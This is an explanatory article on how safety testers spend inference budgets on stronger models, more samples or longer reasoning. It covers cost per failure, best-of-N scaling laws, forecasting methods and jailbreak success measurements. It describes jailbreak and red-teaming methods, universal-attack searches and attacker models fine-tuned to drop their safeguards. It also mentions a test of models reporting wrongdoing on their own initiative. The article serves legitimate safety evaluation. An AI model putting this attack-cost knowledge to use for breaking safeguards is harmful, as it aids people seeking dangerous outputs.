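# Stronger models, more samples or longer reasoning: how to spend a fixed inference budget on AI safety testing

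## The choice, and how its cost is counted

In AI safety testing, developers, government institutes, non-profit evaluators and academics search AI models for harmful or unwanted behaviour. They now do much of this work with language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because one model can probe another in far more conversations than a person could write by hand. Each call to a model costs money, and most teams have a fixed budget for these calls, called an inference budget. They can spend it on a few calls to a frontier model (one of the most capable available), many calls to a cheap one, or calls that let the model reason for longer before it answers.

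Published advice on this choice conflicts, partly because researchers measure budgets in different units. Some count messages to the model under test, some count computation, and some count dollars. A method that looks best in one unit can look poor in another.

### Who does what in a test

The budget question comes up in red-teaming, auditing and writing evaluations. Each has a *target*, the model under test. Usually there is also an *auditor* (called the attacker in red-teaming studies), which is the model that probes the target, and a *judge*, the model that reads a reply or transcript and decides whether it shows a failure. An *attempt* is one complete try at producing a failure, from the auditor's first message to the judge's verdict.

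Red-teaming means trying to get the target to do something its developer trained it to refuse. In *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for attacks that unfold over several messages, the attacker takes one entry from a list of 159 harmful requests and writes a message. The target replies, the judge scores the reply, and a control program then continues the conversation, retries the last message, starts again or stops. The run ends when the judge records a success or the message allowance runs out.

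Auditing starts from a vaguer question, which is whether something is wrong with a model and, if so, what. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) studies fine-tuning services, whose customers upload their own training examples and receive a modified copy of a commercial model. Some customers may be trying to remove the safeguards. The auditor, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, can open the customer's training examples one at a time and ask the original model and the modified copy the same question. When it has gathered enough evidence, it returns a risk score from 0 to 10, with reasons. There is no separate judge. The researchers pick a cut-off and treat every score at or above it as an alarm.

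Evaluation writing produces a set of scenarios that a researcher can reuse on any target. The announcement of Petri, an open-source auditing tool, gives an example. Anthropic's researchers wanted to know when models report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. They placed each target in a fictional organisation as an autonomous agent, gave it a dull job such as summarising documents for a meeting, and buried evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They ran seven models through this scenario and four altered versions, including one in which the organisation's leaders had no part in the wrongdoing. Doing all this by hand means building the tools and documents, running the models, reading the transcripts and adding up the results. With Petri, the auditor and the judge do most of this work.

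### Tokens, turns and the price of an audit

Providers charge for model calls by the *token*, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Output tokens, which the model writes, cost several times more than input tokens, which it reads. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers bill it as output even when the customer never sees it. A setting called *reasoning effort* controls how long the reasoning runs, so a one-line reply at high effort can cost more than a page at low effort.

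In long tests the cost of input matters too, because a model keeps no memory between calls and each new call must contain the whole conversation so far. Providers reduce this cost with prompt caching. They store the results of processing a passage and charge a fraction of the normal input price when a later call begins with the same passage.

Petri illustrates how this affects the bill. Anthropic's alignment team created Petri, and Meridian Labs now develops it with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute. A researcher writes a *seed*, often only a paragraph on what to look for. The auditor uses the seed to invent a user and a setting, then talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. It can also roll the conversation back and try a different approach. The judge then scores the transcript on as many as 38 scales, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*.

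Suppose each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The auditor reads 1,000 tokens of history at its second turn, 2,000 at its third, and 29,000 at its thirtieth. That comes to 435,000 tokens of reading for a conversation only 30,000 tokens long. In general, if each of T turns adds m tokens, the auditor reads m × T(T − 1)/2. Halving the limit to 15 turns cuts the reading to 105,000 tokens, about a quarter of the original. Caching shrinks the sum a good deal. If the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for text the auditor has read before, the 435,000 tokens cost about as much as 70,000 fresh ones. (Petri has an option called "cache", off by default, which is something else: it stores whole model replies for reuse.)

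The judge reads the transcript once, which here means 30,000 tokens plus any branches the auditor abandoned. Extra reasoning by the judge therefore adds to the bill once per audit, while extra reasoning by the auditor adds to it at every turn. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the auditor typically uses the most tokens, and the two main controls on cost are the turn limit and compaction, which condenses the older part of a long conversation but loses some detail. Meridian Labs still recommends a strong model for both roles.

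The full default set has more than 170 seeds, so it can run to 5,100 auditor turns. If each turn is 1,000 tokens, the auditor alone would read about 74 million tokens, before anyone repeats a scenario to see how much the scores vary.

Egler and colleagues measured the cost of a real audit. With access to the training data and to both versions of the model, their auditor took about 24 turns and several minutes, and the average audit cost about one dollar. The fine-tuning job cost 120 dollars on average, so the audit added less than one per cent. The experiment required 20 audits on each of 13 modified models, so testing a single choice of tools cost about 260 dollars. Further tools, such as an automatic summary of the whole training set, raised the cost of each audit.

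A dollar cost applies to one particular design, and it can change with the *scaffold*, the program around a model that supplies its tools, context and control flow. *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework* reports that simpleaudit, a smaller alternative to Petri, had a token cost per run about 1.7 times lower than Petri's under matched conditions.

### Cost per failure

The cost of finding a failure depends on both the cost of an attempt and the chance that it works. Here c is the cost of one attempt, and p is the *per-attempt success probability*, the chance that one attempt on a given behaviour produces a real failure. If attempts are independent and p stays fixed, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average, so the average cost of finding a failure is c/p.

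In an invented example, a cheap model costs 0.05 dollars per attempt and succeeds 2 per cent of the time, so finding one failure takes 50 attempts on average and costs 2.50 dollars. A strong model costs 1 dollar per attempt and succeeds 10 per cent of the time, so finding one failure takes ten attempts on average and costs 10 dollars. The strong model succeeds five times as often, but each attempt costs twenty times as much, so each failure it finds costs four times as much. It would have to succeed 40 per cent of the time to match the cheap model's cost per failure.

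The same calculation applies to the fine-tuning audits. Egler and colleagues set the alarm to go off for 1 per cent of audits of harmless models, and the one-dollar auditor then caught 20.3 per cent of the malicious ones, or about 5 dollars per catch. That figure assumes every customer is malicious. If only one in a hundred is, the provider audits a hundred jobs for each malicious one, and the cost per catch rises to about 490 dollars, excluding the cost of investigating false alarms. In a real search, p has to include the chance that there is anything to find.

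The value of p also depends on the target model. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single attack attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For requests about chemical weapons in November 2026, it was 5.7 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At the same cost per attempt, breaking the OpenAI model's safeguards would cost about four times as much.

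The formula assumes that p stays constant over repeated attempts, that finding a known failure again is worth as much as finding a new one, and that recognising a real failure costs nothing. It also does not account for behaviours on which the cheap model's p is zero, which matters in practice. On BB Arena, a company-run benchmark where models look for security holes in 100 test systems, the model with the lowest price per solved system in November 2026, 1.24 dollars, solved nine. The leader solved 22, including at least 13 that the cheaper model did not. Later sections test these assumptions against experiments.

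### Why success at equal numbers of queries misleads

Red-teaming papers usually report an *attack success rate at N*, the share of tested behaviours for which at least one of N attempts succeeds. We can calculate this rate for the two invented models, assuming for simplicity that every behaviour has the same p.

| | Cheap model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per attempt (dollars) | 0.05 | 1.00 |
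| Success rate after 10 attempts each | 18% | 65% |
| Attempts that 10 dollars buys | 200 | 10 |
| Success rate after 10 dollars each | 98% | 65% |

The strong model would rank far ahead in a paper that gave both models ten attempts, but the cheap model is the better buy for a tester with ten dollars.

A success rate can also hide how hard the target was to break. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on attacks that defeat a model's safeguards across many requests, Davies said the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, while the success rate stayed at 100 per cent.

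Cryptographers have long rated a system by its work factor, the computation an adversary needs to break it. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to language models by counting floating-point operations (FLOPs), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. A model with N parameters, or learned weights, uses roughly 2 × N × L operations to process L tokens. The researchers add up this figure for the target, the judge and, if the method uses one, the attacker. They then plot the share of behaviours broken against the total and use the curve to find how much compute it takes to break half of them.

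On one open model with 8 billion parameters and no safety training, all three attack methods tested reached 100 per cent success within ten queries, so they were equal by the usual measure. But the compute they needed to succeed on half of the behaviours ranged from 9.2 trillion to 59.3 trillion operations, a 6.4-fold difference. Within a single model, the compute needed to reach that point also varied about fivefold between categories of harmful request. An average p can therefore hide some failures that take very little compute to produce.

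FLOPs have two drawbacks as a budget unit. First, they rise with model size, whether or not the target is more robust. When Ehghaghi and colleagues moved from a target of 0.5 billion parameters to a related one of 7 billion, the FLOPs used by their most compute-intensive method rose twentyfold. The larger model needs fourteen times the compute per token, so most of the apparent gain in robustness is due to its size. Second, FLOPs are hard to count for commercial models, because providers rarely publish parameter counts. Ehghaghi and colleagues used open models of at most 8 billion parameters.

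Zhang and colleagues also counted messages, and tested how attack methods perform when each gets the same small number. They ran five published multi-turn methods twice, first with their original settings and up to 50 exchanges with the target, then with at most 10 exchanges, three retries per turn and no restarting the conversation. They also counted successes a second way, accepting only those that three different judges all confirmed. The results below are for OpenAI's GPT-5, as percentages of the 159 requests.

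| Method | Up to 50 exchanges | At most 10 exchanges | At most 10, three judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1 | 45.9 | 11.3 |
| FITD | 71.1 | 65.4 | 7.6 |
| XTeaming | 56.6 | 31.8 | 25.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Crescendo | 24.1 | 24.8 | 18.3 |

The smaller budget lowered Chain of Attack's score by 35 points but did not lower Crescendo's. With equal budgets and equal judging, Crescendo rose from last place to second, and it came first on the study's three other targets. Much of the other methods' published lead came from more search or more lenient judging. The study caps exchanges with the target but not the tokens the attacker uses to prepare each message, so two methods with ten exchanges each can still differ widely in cost.

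*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the Berkeley non-profit research group FAR.AI, measures cost in dollars. The researchers tested the flagship models of four companies in July 2026. They used a program to assemble candidate attacks at random from a library of known components, then looked for "universal" attacks, which succeed on at least 75 per cent of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Among 1,000 candidates, 63 were universal against xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 against Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Spending per universal attack found was about 58 dollars for Grok and 278 dollars for Gemini. This is the same c/p calculation, applied to whole candidate attacks instead of single attempts.

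The search found no universal attack on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so calculating a price would mean dividing by zero. Timm and colleagues instead use a standard statistical bound. If n tries produce no success, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. From this they estimate that an attacker would have to spend more than 14,200 dollars to find a universal attack on either model, if one exists. The bound also matters for any audit that finds no failures, since a hundred attempts without one are compatible with a p of 3 per cent.

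The report's appendix calculates a thriftier attacker's cost as the price per attempt times the number of candidates tried times the attempts spent on each. Most of the saving comes from reducing the attempts per candidate. Proving that a candidate is universal takes about 103 requests, so the attacker first tries each one on eight and drops it unless at least half succeed. This screen cut the median cost across five fields from $925 to $164 for Grok 4.5, and from about $3,300 to $393 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 30-request screen saved less, with median costs of $323 and $979 respectively.

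The appendix method also discounts near-duplicate finds, and the choice of method changes the price a lot. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives the price of breaking Grok 4.5 on cyberattack requests as 24 dollars, while the appendix gives 206 dollars. The order of the models was the same at every setting that Timm and colleagues tried, so the ranking deserves more trust than any single price. They also present the figures as a better guide to ranking than to exact prices, because the calculations assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit.

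The cost per attempt also leaves out the time of human experts. When experts chose the combinations, 385 of 500 candidates (77 per cent) proved universal against Grok 4.5, up from 63 of 1,000 (6 per cent) under random search. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate rose from 2 to 46 per cent. Neither a stronger model nor longer reasoning produced these gains.

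## What more samples buy

The simplest way to spend a budget is to make the same kind of attempt many times. Take one behaviour with a fixed per-attempt success probability, p. An attempt finds nothing with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all N of them find nothing with probability (1 − p)^N, and in every other case the tester has at least one failure:

success after N attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^N

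Researchers call this *best-of-N* sampling. With p = 0.02, the tester has a 64 per cent chance of succeeding within 50 attempts and needs 149 attempts for a 95 per cent chance. Reaching 95 per cent takes about 3/p attempts, three times the average of 1/p needed for a first success. Since the attempts are independent, a tester can run them all at once, though that gives up the saving from stopping at the first success.

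The judge's mistakes accumulate with repeated sampling according to the same formula. If the judge wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless replies, then after 100 attempts at each behaviour it will have flagged at least one reply for 63 per cent of behaviours, even if the target never fails.

### Why the average rises more slowly

A safety test covers many behaviours, and p differs between them. Suppose a test covers three behaviours, with p of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002, an average of 0.074. The table compares them with three behaviours that all have p = 0.074.

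| Attempts per behaviour | Average success, equal p | Average success, unequal p |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 37% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 68% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 95% |

When p differs between behaviours, 100 attempts are almost certain to break the easiest one and have an 87 per cent chance of breaking the middle one, but only an 18 per cent chance with the hardest. Nearly all the progress from further attempts comes from the hardest behaviour.

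Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found the same pattern in real data. They used existing collections of attempts by small language models at 128 mathematics problems and attempts to jailbreak several well-known models on 159 harmful requests. Earlier researchers had noticed that average success in both collections approached 100 per cent along a power law, with the remaining gap shrinking in proportion to N^(−a) for some constant a. This was puzzling because the formula for a single behaviour makes the gap shrink much faster, exponentially. When Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each problem separately, the gap did shrink exponentially. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few problems had a tiny p.

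They also proved that the average follows a power law with exponent a if, and under mild assumptions only if, the density of p across behaviours is proportional to p^(a − 1) near zero. The behaviours still unbroken after N attempts are mostly those with p below about 1/N. Under this condition, the share of behaviours with p below 1/N is proportional to (1/N)^a, so the unbroken share falls at that rate too. With a = 1, ten times as many attempts cut the unbroken share to a tenth of its previous value. With a = 0.4, they cut it only to about 40 per cent of that value.

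Average success against one model in the jailbreak data, Meta's Llama 3 8B, rose faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues trace this to the distribution of p. Every request succeeded against that model within the sampling budget, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the rise.

If the power law has a of 1 or less, the average of 1/p across behaviours is infinite, and so is the average cost per failure, c/p. A tester who keeps sampling each behaviour until it breaks therefore has an infinite expected cost. The tester needs a cap on attempts per behaviour, and the useful measure is how many behaviours they can break with a given budget. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same power law for general problem-solving and converts it into problems solved per unit of cost.

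### Predicting 1,000 attempts from 100

If the shape of the curve is known, a small trial can forecast a large one. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method for this, SABER, in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that p follows a Beta distribution across behaviours, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. When a is small, p is close to zero for many behaviours. The tester makes n attempts on each behaviour, counts the successes, and finds the values of a and b that make those counts most likely.

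On a behaviour picked at random, the first attempt succeeds with probability a/(a + b). A failed attempt is evidence that the behaviour is one of the hard ones, so after i failures the next attempt succeeds with probability only a/(a + b + i). Multiplying the chances of failure together gives the share of behaviours still unbroken after N attempts, a product that *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) writes out exactly. For large N it simplifies to the law that Feng and colleagues use:

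success after N attempts ≈ 1 − [Γ(a + b)/Γ(b)] × N^(−a)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. The term in square brackets is a constant that sets the starting level, while a sets the speed. The constant drops out if the tester already has a measured success rate at n attempts. This gives the "anchored" version:

success at N ≈ 1 − (1 − success at n) × (n/N)^a

Suppose a = 0.4 and the tester has broken 60 per cent of behaviours at 100 attempts each, leaving 40 per cent unbroken. Ten times as many attempts would multiply the unbroken share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.40. That leaves 16 per cent unbroken, so the predicted success rate at 1,000 attempts is 84 per cent. Reaching 95 per cent would take about 18,000 attempts. With a cheap model at 0.05 dollars per attempt, testing would cost 5 dollars per behaviour for 60 per cent success, 50 dollars for 84 per cent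 and about 900 dollars for 95 per cent.

The forecast for 1,000 attempts would drop to 75 per cent if a were 0.2 and rise to 94 per cent if it were 0.8. Under Feng and colleagues' formula, risk grows slowly with more attempts when a is small, although they remark at one point that it grows quickly.

The researchers tested SABER's forecasts on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, using three attack methods, two targets and two judges. For each of the twelve combinations, they made 100 attempts per request, forecast the success rate at 1,000 attempts, and compared it with the measured rate. The anchored forecast missed by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler forecast, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true success probability, missed by 12.04 points. It fails on requests that never succeeded in the first 100 attempts because it assumes they never will.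 SABER's worst miss was about 6 points, a forecast of 82.5 per cent when the measured rate was 88.6.

The method also works with less data. In one combination, ten attempts per request gave a forecast of 93.1 per cent success at 50 attempts, and the true figure was 93.3. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40 raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9. Feng and colleagues also used 200 attempts per request to forecast how many attempts a tester would need to reach 95 per cent success. For three combinations the forecasts were 466, 382 and 197, and the true figures were 484, 320 and 223.

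The value of a differs between attack methods, so a ranking based on one attempt can reverse with more attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, the Augmentation method had a lower single-attempt success rate than ADV-LLM but overtook it by 15 attempts. At 200 attempts, Augmentation reached 83.3 per cent and ADV-LLM 66.9 per cent. At 1,000, they reached 92.6 and 75.2 per cent. This fivefold increase in attempts cut Augmentation's unbroken share by more than half and ADV-LLM's by only a quarter, so the value of a is about 0.5 for Augmentation and 0.2 for ADV-LLM. If both curves continued at those rates, Augmentation would reach 95 per cent after about 2,200 attempts and ADV-LLM after several million. A pilot that compares two attackers on a single attempt each can therefore pick the wrong one for a large budget.

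### How far a forecast can reach

The Beta model replaced two weaker methods. The usual one was to plot success against attempts on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line through the points. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this method in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*. The points come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law also holds only for large N, so a line fitted to a small trial may not hold as N grows. When they compared forecasts with the results of 10,000 real attempts per problem, the straight line sometimes predicted success rates above 100 per cent. The other method, proposed by Schaeffer and colleagues, sorts the observed success rates into bins before fitting a curve, and it consistently underestimated success at large N. Fitting the Beta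 model directly to the counts gave the most accurate forecasts across all the models and data sets they tried.

The Beta shape also has some support. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, a single Beta distribution scored better than a mixture of several in 95 per cent of the fits to repeated tasks, on a standard statistical criterion that penalises extra parameters.

Even a good fit to a small trial does not determine the success rate with more attempts. Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that n attempts per task reveal only the averages of p, p², p³ and so on up to pⁿ. The success rate at a larger N also depends on higher powers, so two different distributions of p can produce exactly the same results at n attempts and diverge afterwards. Only more attempts per task, not more tasks, can narrow the possibilities.

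Singh and Singh took a public data set with 10,000 attempts per task and worked out what a tester could have inferred from fewer. For Meta's Llama-3-70B on competition mathematics, 16 attempts per task were compatible with anything from 0.003 to 7.6 per cent of tasks remaining unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure was 3.1 per cent. With 64 attempts per task, the range narrowed to between 3.08 and 3.19 per cent.

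They also checked the Beta forecast itself, fitted to 64 attempts. On a set of simpler school mathematics problems, it understated the unsolved share at 1,000 attempts by a factor of at least 85. One of the 127 tasks caused the error. The model solved that task about once in 770 attempts and every other task at least one time in five, and a single outlier like this barely affects a smooth curve fitted to the whole set.

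These results conflict less with SABER's small errors than they appear to. The 85-fold error is only about 0.2 percentage points of success, because almost every task was solved either way. On the other three sets that Singh and Singh examined, the Beta forecast was off by 1 to 4 points. Such forecasts are good enough for deciding whether to run another 900 attempts per behaviour, but they are a poor basis for claiming that only one behaviour in 100,000 would survive a determined attacker.

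### Returns measured in 2026

Recent experiments show how long the slow part of the curve can be. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five open models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, with no jailbreak. For each request, they took each model's most likely reply, then sampled 10,000 replies. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

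| Target | Most likely reply only | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge error could account for some of the rise. With 10,000 replies per request, a judge that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000 would mark 63 per cent of requests as broken. The judge must have erred less often than that on Olmo's replies, because Olmo's figure is only 17.9 per cent. If the judge is about equally accurate on all five models, most of the rise for the two Llama models and Qwen is real.

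The experiment also shows that it matters a great deal which part of an attempt the tester repeats. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial intent, and the rewording often changed the chance of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated probability rose from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent. No tester could afford enough repeats of the original wording to match that. Each new wording draws a new value of p, whereas repeating a wording keeps the same one. Much of what an auditor model contributes to best-of-N comes from this variety.

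*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, May 2026) is a red-teaming study that allowed up to 100 attempts on each of 50 harmful behaviours. Each new attempt drew on the results of earlier ones, so this is not pure best-of-N sampling. The results below count replies that the judge scored 4 or higher on a 0-to-5 harm scale.

| Target | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
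|---|---|---|---|
| qwen3-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| llama3.1:70B | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss:20B | 76% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-oss:120B | 40% | 74% | 90% |

On the weakest target, attempts after the tenth added nothing. On the strongest, each attempt between the 10th and the 50th added an average of 0.85 points, and each later attempt added an average of 0.32. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient.

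Their stricter measure, which counts only replies with the full score of 5, does not show this for the strongest target. Its success rate was 28 per cent at 10 attempts, 46 at 50 and 72 at 100, so the last 50 attempts added more than the 40 before them. The test covered 50 behaviours, so those gains were 13 behaviours and 9, a difference of only four. Still, stopping at 50 attempts would have missed more than a third of the most serious failures found. The point at which returns start to diminish depends on how severe a failure the tester is looking for.

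### When the cheap model's p is zero

The Beta distribution assigns zero probability to p being exactly zero, so the law predicts that every behaviour breaks eventually. Feng and colleagues note in an appendix that some requests may be unbreakable for a given combination of attacker, target and judge. If a share π of behaviours is unbreakable, the success rate levels off at 1 − π however many attempts the tester makes.

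This can reverse the comparison between cheap and strong models. In the earlier example, the cheap model (0.05 dollars per attempt, p = 0.02) beat the strong one (1 dollar, p = 0.10) when each p held for every behaviour. Suppose instead that the cheap model has p = 0.02 on only half the behaviours and p = 0 on the rest, while the strong model is unchanged.

| Spending per behaviour | Cheap model | Strong model |
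|---|---|---|
| 1 dollar | 17% (20 attempts) | 10% (1 attempt) |
| 5 dollars | 43% (100 attempts) | 41% (5 attempts) |
| 10 dollars | 49% (200 attempts) | 65% (10 attempts) |
| 20 dollars | 50% (400 attempts) | 88% (20 attempts) |

The cheap model is ahead up to a little over 5 dollars per behaviour. By then it has broken nearly all of the half of behaviours it can break, so further spending adds almost nothing. The cheap model would therefore come out ahead in a published comparison at 1 dollar and behind in one at 20 dollars, and each result would be correct for its budget.

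The table assumes that the tester spends the full sum on every behaviour. With either model, a tester does better by stopping at the first success and spending the money saved on behaviours that are still unbroken. The crossover then comes slightly earlier, at an average of about $4.70 per behaviour.

Using both models in turn is slightly better still. Breaking every behaviour with the strong model alone costs 10 dollars per behaviour on average. Trying the cheap model 50 times first, then using the strong model on the behaviours it fails to break, lowers the average to about 8.90 dollars. The saving is only 11 per cent because about 60 per cent of the cheap model's attempts go to behaviours it can never break.

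Nobody knows in advance which behaviours have p = 0, and a run of failures cannot prove it. In the data that Singh and Singh used, Llama-3-70B failed 10,000 times in a row on 87 of 140 programming-contest problems. Its p on those problems might be zero or one in a million. A tester with an ordinary budget is unlikely to see a success in either case, so the money is better spent on a different model or a different kind of attempt.

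### Finding a failure and estimating how rare it is

So far the aim has been to find at least one failure. But a developer deciding whether to release a model often needs to estimate how frequently a failure will occur once millions of people use it. A budget allocation that works well for finding a failure can work badly for estimating its frequency.

In the worked example, the Beta model with a = 0.4 and b = 11.5 gives 60 per cent success at 100 attempts. The first attempt on a new behaviour succeeds 3.4 per cent of the time, but after 100 unsuccessful attempts on a behaviour, the next succeeds only 0.36 per cent of the time. At 0.05 dollars an attempt, the expected cost of finding a failure rises from about 1.50 dollars to 14. A tester looking for failures should move on to new behaviours well before then, or switch to the strong model if 10 per cent of its attempts still succeed on the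 remaining behaviours.

Someone estimating the curve should do the reverse, because the success rate at large N depends almost entirely on the hardest behaviours, and extra attempts on an easy one add almost no information. Kazdan and colleagues therefore give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, breaking ties in favour of the one with the fewest attempts. In simulations, this helped most when there were a few very hard problems and many easy ones. On real data, they could not tell how much of the improvement came from this method and how much from the better curve fit. Their analysis assumes that attempts on a problem are independent and have a fixed success probability p, so it does not cover attackers that learn from earlier attempts.

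Estimating the rate of a rare failure by plain sampling takes many samples. If a harmful reply occurs once in 10,000, then 500 samples will contain none 95 per cent of the time. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed with *importance sampling*. They sample from an unsafe version of the target, which they make by adding a vector to its internal activations that shifts it towards harmful replies. They then weight each harmful reply to correct for the change, so one that the unsafe version produces 1,000 times as often as the real target counts as one-thousandth of a failure. The average of these weighted counts is an unbiased estimate of the real target's failure rate.

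This works well only if the unsafe version stays close to the target, because a large mismatch makes the weights erratic. Angell and colleagues blend the two models, or let the unsafe one write only the opening of each reply, and use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. In tests for sycophancy and made-up facts, the advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

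The method requires the target's weights, so outside testers cannot use it on most commercial models, and the experiments covered only single replies from models that do not reason at length. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026), both from September, continue work on the problem. The second concerns models that a tester can only query.

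A test can also miss rare failures because of the queries it uses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a query's *elicitation probability* as the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Much of the risk in a large deployment comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, which a small test is unlikely to include. But the highest probability in a sample grows predictably with sample size, so a tester can extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment.

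Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^(−6), and the riskiest of 1,000 has 10^(−4). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. In the forecast, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries. That gives about 10^(−2.7), or one in 460, for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and about one in 60 for the riskiest of 100,000. Jones and colleagues fit this trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

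In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000. Of these forecasts, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, the method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful reply, which a developer can calculate directly from the model without sampling. This takes little compute, but it ignores every other way of phrasing the same harmful answer. Angell and colleagues' estimates include these other phrasings, and the team also used them to forecast the risk from unseen queries.

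Jones and colleagues then used their forecasts to choose between a cheap and a strong attacker. For the same money, a tester could have Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku write many queries or have the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 10 to 100 times fewer. Using a pilot of 100 to 1,000 queries from each model, they forecast which model would produce the single most dangerous query once the full budget was spent. The forecasts were right for 63 per cent of 223 combinations of budget, price ratio and pilot size. Always picking the model that won more often would have been right for 54 per cent.

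The forecast was more accurate when the choice of model mattered more. It was right 79 per cent of the time when the two models' best queries differed by more than a factor of 100. In one such comparison, Sonnet's queries were more dangerous than the same number of Haiku's, and they improved faster as the number of queries grew. The forecast still correctly favoured Haiku, because ten times as many Haiku queries could be generated at the same cost, and that larger set reached a higher probability.

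## What a stronger model buys

The examples so far assumed that a strong model succeeds more often per attempt than a cheap one. Several teams have now measured the difference, and it depends on how the auditor's ability compares with the target's. A better auditor adds a few percentage points to the success rate against a weak target, but can raise it from near zero to a useful level against the best-defended targets of 2026.

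An attempt succeeds only if the auditor thinks of an approach that the target's training did not cover and follows up when a reply leaves an opening. If a model never does this, its chance of success on each attempt (p) is zero, and more attempts won't help.

### Success and the capability gap

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The 22 attackers were open models from families such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen. The 29 targets also included closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers first removed the attackers' safeguards by fine-tuning each one on about 1,500 harmful examples, because safety-trained models usually refuse to take part in red-teaming. They then ran four published attack methods with each pair on 50 HarmBench behaviours, allowing up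 to 25 attempts per behaviour, and kept the highest of the four success rates.

They measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam in academic subjects. An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rose almost in a straight line with its exam score. (They give the rank correlation as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another.)

For any one target, the relationship has to bend, because a success rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 100 per cent. Panfilov and colleagues handle this with the logit, ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the range from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. They apply it to the exam scores and to the success rate, then fit a straight line:

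capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

logit(success rate) = k × gap + b

The line becomes an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, when converted back to percentages. The slope k measures how much a better attacker helps, and b reflects how well the target resists an attacker of equal ability. Across most targets, the median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. An attacker that matches its target therefore breaks about 31 per cent of behaviours within 25 attempts, and each further unit of gap multiplies the odds of success by 5.6.

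The table uses the median curve to estimate roughly how much a more capable attacker helps against a target that scores 0.70 on the exam. The third column assumes that attempts are independent and that p is the same for every behaviour. This is only roughly true, since these attackers saw the results of their earlier attempts.

| Attacker's exam score | Success within 25 attempts | Implied p | Price per attempt that gives equal value (weakest = 1) |
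|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 5% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 0.50 | 9% | 0.4% | 2 |
| 0.60 | 17% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| 0.80 | 54% | 3.0% | 15 |

An attacker that scores 0.60 is worth buying over one that scores 0.40 if it costs less than 3.8 times as much per attempt. The strongest attacker in the study scored about 0.62, so the last row is an extrapolation. Even in that row, a model that cost twenty times as much per attempt as the weakest one would also cost more per failure.

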